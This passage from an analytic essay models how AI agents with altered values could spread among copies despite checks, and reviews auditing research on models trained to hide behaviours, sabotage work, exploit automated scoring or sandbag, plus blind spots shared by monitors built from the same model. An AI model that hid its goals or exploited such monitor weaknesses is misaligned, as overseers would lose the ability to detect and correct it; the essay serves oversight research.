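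The company would have trouble noticing this, because after six months its check catches only about 6% of the remaining variants and so reports fewer and fewer, just as it would if the variants were disappearing. Improving the check from 50% to 100% on the kinds it already finds would not delay the point at which variants become the majority. A second, different kind of check would need to catch only a little over 9% of the variants the first one misses each month to make them decline.

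How much this matters over ten years depends on where the variants come from. At a rate of one change in 10,000 copies, accidents would produce about 12 variants among the company's 120,000 copies. If one in a hundred were undetectable and had a 10% advantage, there would be about a 2% chance of such a variant arising and surviving while still rare. But if the company fine-tunes its agents and keeps those that do best on its tests, undetected faults will be more common than that, because selection then favours agents that pass the tests despite their faults, as in Harris's model of deception.

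### What a matching file leaves open

The value of r is almost 1 for unauthorised changes to a weights file, because a checksum misses so few of them. No plausible advantage from such a change could make up for that. But the calculation covers only the file, and an agent's behaviour also depends on the software that runs it.

In 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 models had become worse since their release. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same frozen file, and that the company saw no way for drift to happen. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the reply on his website.

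The following year, Claude's answers did get worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three infrastructure bugs. The first sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the compiler that translates code for the chips, could exclude the most probable next token from consideration. Anthropic admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture" the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It deployed the first fix on 2 September, four weeks after the first bug appeared.

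These bugs affected quality rather than values, and no later copy inherited them, so selection could not act on them. But they show that a model's behaviour can change for weeks while the checksum on its weights stays correct. Software checksums would not have been enough either, because two of the bugs came from changes Anthropic itself had deployed.

### How often audits find altered values

The company can only find out whether an agent's values have changed by testing what the agent does or examining how it works inside. *AGI and Lock-in* is fairly optimistic about this. The testers could be copies of the system they test, and since they would usually be at least as capable as that system, they could recognise the weaknesses in their own tests. They could start with tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones if they grew more suspicious. If the institution wanted more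 capable systems, it could make each one only slightly stronger than its testers and have several testers examine every decision.

Tools for reading a system's internal computations might also show why it behaved well, or let testers change its beliefs and see what it would do if it were sure nobody was testing it. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution willing to devote a lot of resources to such transparency would more likely than not achieve it eventually.

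Present methods are some way from checking well enough to hold selection back. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to it. An automated auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the altered model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average across all the tools was 22.2%.

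Even a 22% chance of detection per audit would be enough to hold back a variant with an advantage of up to 28%, if the company audited every agent monthly and each audit's chance of success were independent. The results give little support for assuming independence. Using conversation alone, the auditor identified a strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. It recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in one run of 16, or about 6%, which is too low to stop a variant with a 10% advantage. Two other tools each found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

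Using a different kind of check can therefore help far more than repeating the old one, as in the earlier example. But on the hardest models, the auditor did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with conversation alone, and some of them caused it to pursue false leads.

These percentages are at best a rough guide to r. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, and the narrow training that created the behaviours may also make it easier, since it can leave clearer traces than values that emerge gradually. But a company may only need to notice that something has changed, without identifying what, and a stronger auditor might do better.

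Human auditors have done well in small trials. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's test of its own procedure on five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage the company's work. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The researcher recovered it by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

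Catching all three saboteurs is encouraging, but they had no training in concealment, and three is a small sample. A procedure that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

Concealment makes the task harder. In an earlier game that Anthropic organised, four teams examined a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the automated scoring used to train it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three teams succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, whereas *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a successful team that had the weights and training data.

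Giving a detector more access to a model's internal activity does not always improve detection. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies told by four language models and varied how much of each model's internal activity the detectors could see. Seeing one internal layer made a large difference, and further layers added little. On kinds of lie absent from the training examples, more access sometimes did not help, although larger detectors still did. A company that measures r on the faults it has thought of may therefore overestimate r for the faults it has not.

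### Asking the model, and removing sound agents by mistake

Another approach gets altered models to describe themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one base model into hundreds of versions with known behaviours. They then trained one small set of added weights that made each version describe its own behaviour, and attached the same weights to models outside the training set. An auditor with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs on the 56 AuditBench models, close to the 58% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best tool.

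On a copy of the model from Anthropic's game, the tool revealed 16 of the 52 habits the model had learned in order to get high scores from the automated scorer, but it never identified the objective behind them. A company that corrected those 16 habits might believe it had restored the original values even though the underlying objective remained.

The tool also raises false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that deliberately hid some of their abilities, which ten other methods had failed to identify reliably. It reported this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of answers, but also in 15.8% of answers from other altered models that did not have it. If checks remove a share f of the original agents by mistake, the originals lose ground too, and the threshold becomes

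**r > (s + f) / (1 + s)**

With f = 0.158 and a 10% advantage, the checks must remove more than 23.5% of the variants each month instead of 9.1%. A company that removed agents after a single such answer, and saw the same rates among its own agents, would exceed that threshold. It would also remove about 158 sound agents a month for a one in three chance of catching a lone variant. It would lose fewer sound agents if it used the answer as a reason to examine an agent more closely.

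### Flaws that every copy has

The calculations treat the checks as separate from the agents, but the company may well use copies of the same model for both. Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor AI agents on its own systems and to help assess new Claude models, according to Treutlein and colleagues, who warn that a model with bad aims could undermine this work. Even without bad aims, if the original model treats skipping a fraud check as harmless, the copy that reviews an agent's work will too, and r for that fault will be close to zero.

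Adding more reviewers of the same kind does not make up for the blind spots they share. *AGI and Lock-in* recognises that testers might change their own values when they read whatever changed the tested system, but suggests that a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm and have everyone reset. If ten testers each have an 80% chance of being misled and react independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one is not misled. If they are exact copies that react in the same way to the same material, the chance is 20%. People, or reviewers built from another developer's model, are more likely to notice what the copies all miss, though they will have their own blind spots.

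If the company's agents share a flaw that makes them misjudge a certain type of insurance claim, they will also misjudge it for everyone who submits one. Claude is in a similar position. Many people with different intentions may send it the same message, so in Claude's constitution Anthropic tells the model to treat its responses as "more like *policies* than individual choices".

Shenoy and colleagues found that such inherited flaws are harder to expose. When they gave a model one of two hidden behaviours after training their tool, the model described it in 22% or 26% of answers, depending on the behaviour. When the base model used to train the tool already had the behaviour, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. This was still better than direct questioning, which had revealed nothing.

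Selection can't remove a flaw that all the copies share. Checks against the original file would even block an improvement, because an agent that happened to lose the flaw would no longer match and the company would discard it. The better the company is at preserving its agents' values, the more important it is to choose the right ones at the start.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the original model has a seriously mistaken value. With exact copying, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 agents will have it in ten years. If the company had used 1,000 independently built models, each with the same 10% chance, about 100 of them would almost certainly be faulty. The expected number of faulty agents is the same, but the company could compare the faulty ones with the other 900, and most of its customers would be dealing with sound agents.

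Anthropic gives broad safety priority over Claude's other ethical values mainly because it worries that its attempt to instil good values will fail. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the same problem for whole societies. Stable institutions could help liberal democracy survive, but they could also threaten humanity's future if their values were poorly chosen and too rigid. The company can keep a way to correct its master file, but this also leaves a way for someone to make the file worse.
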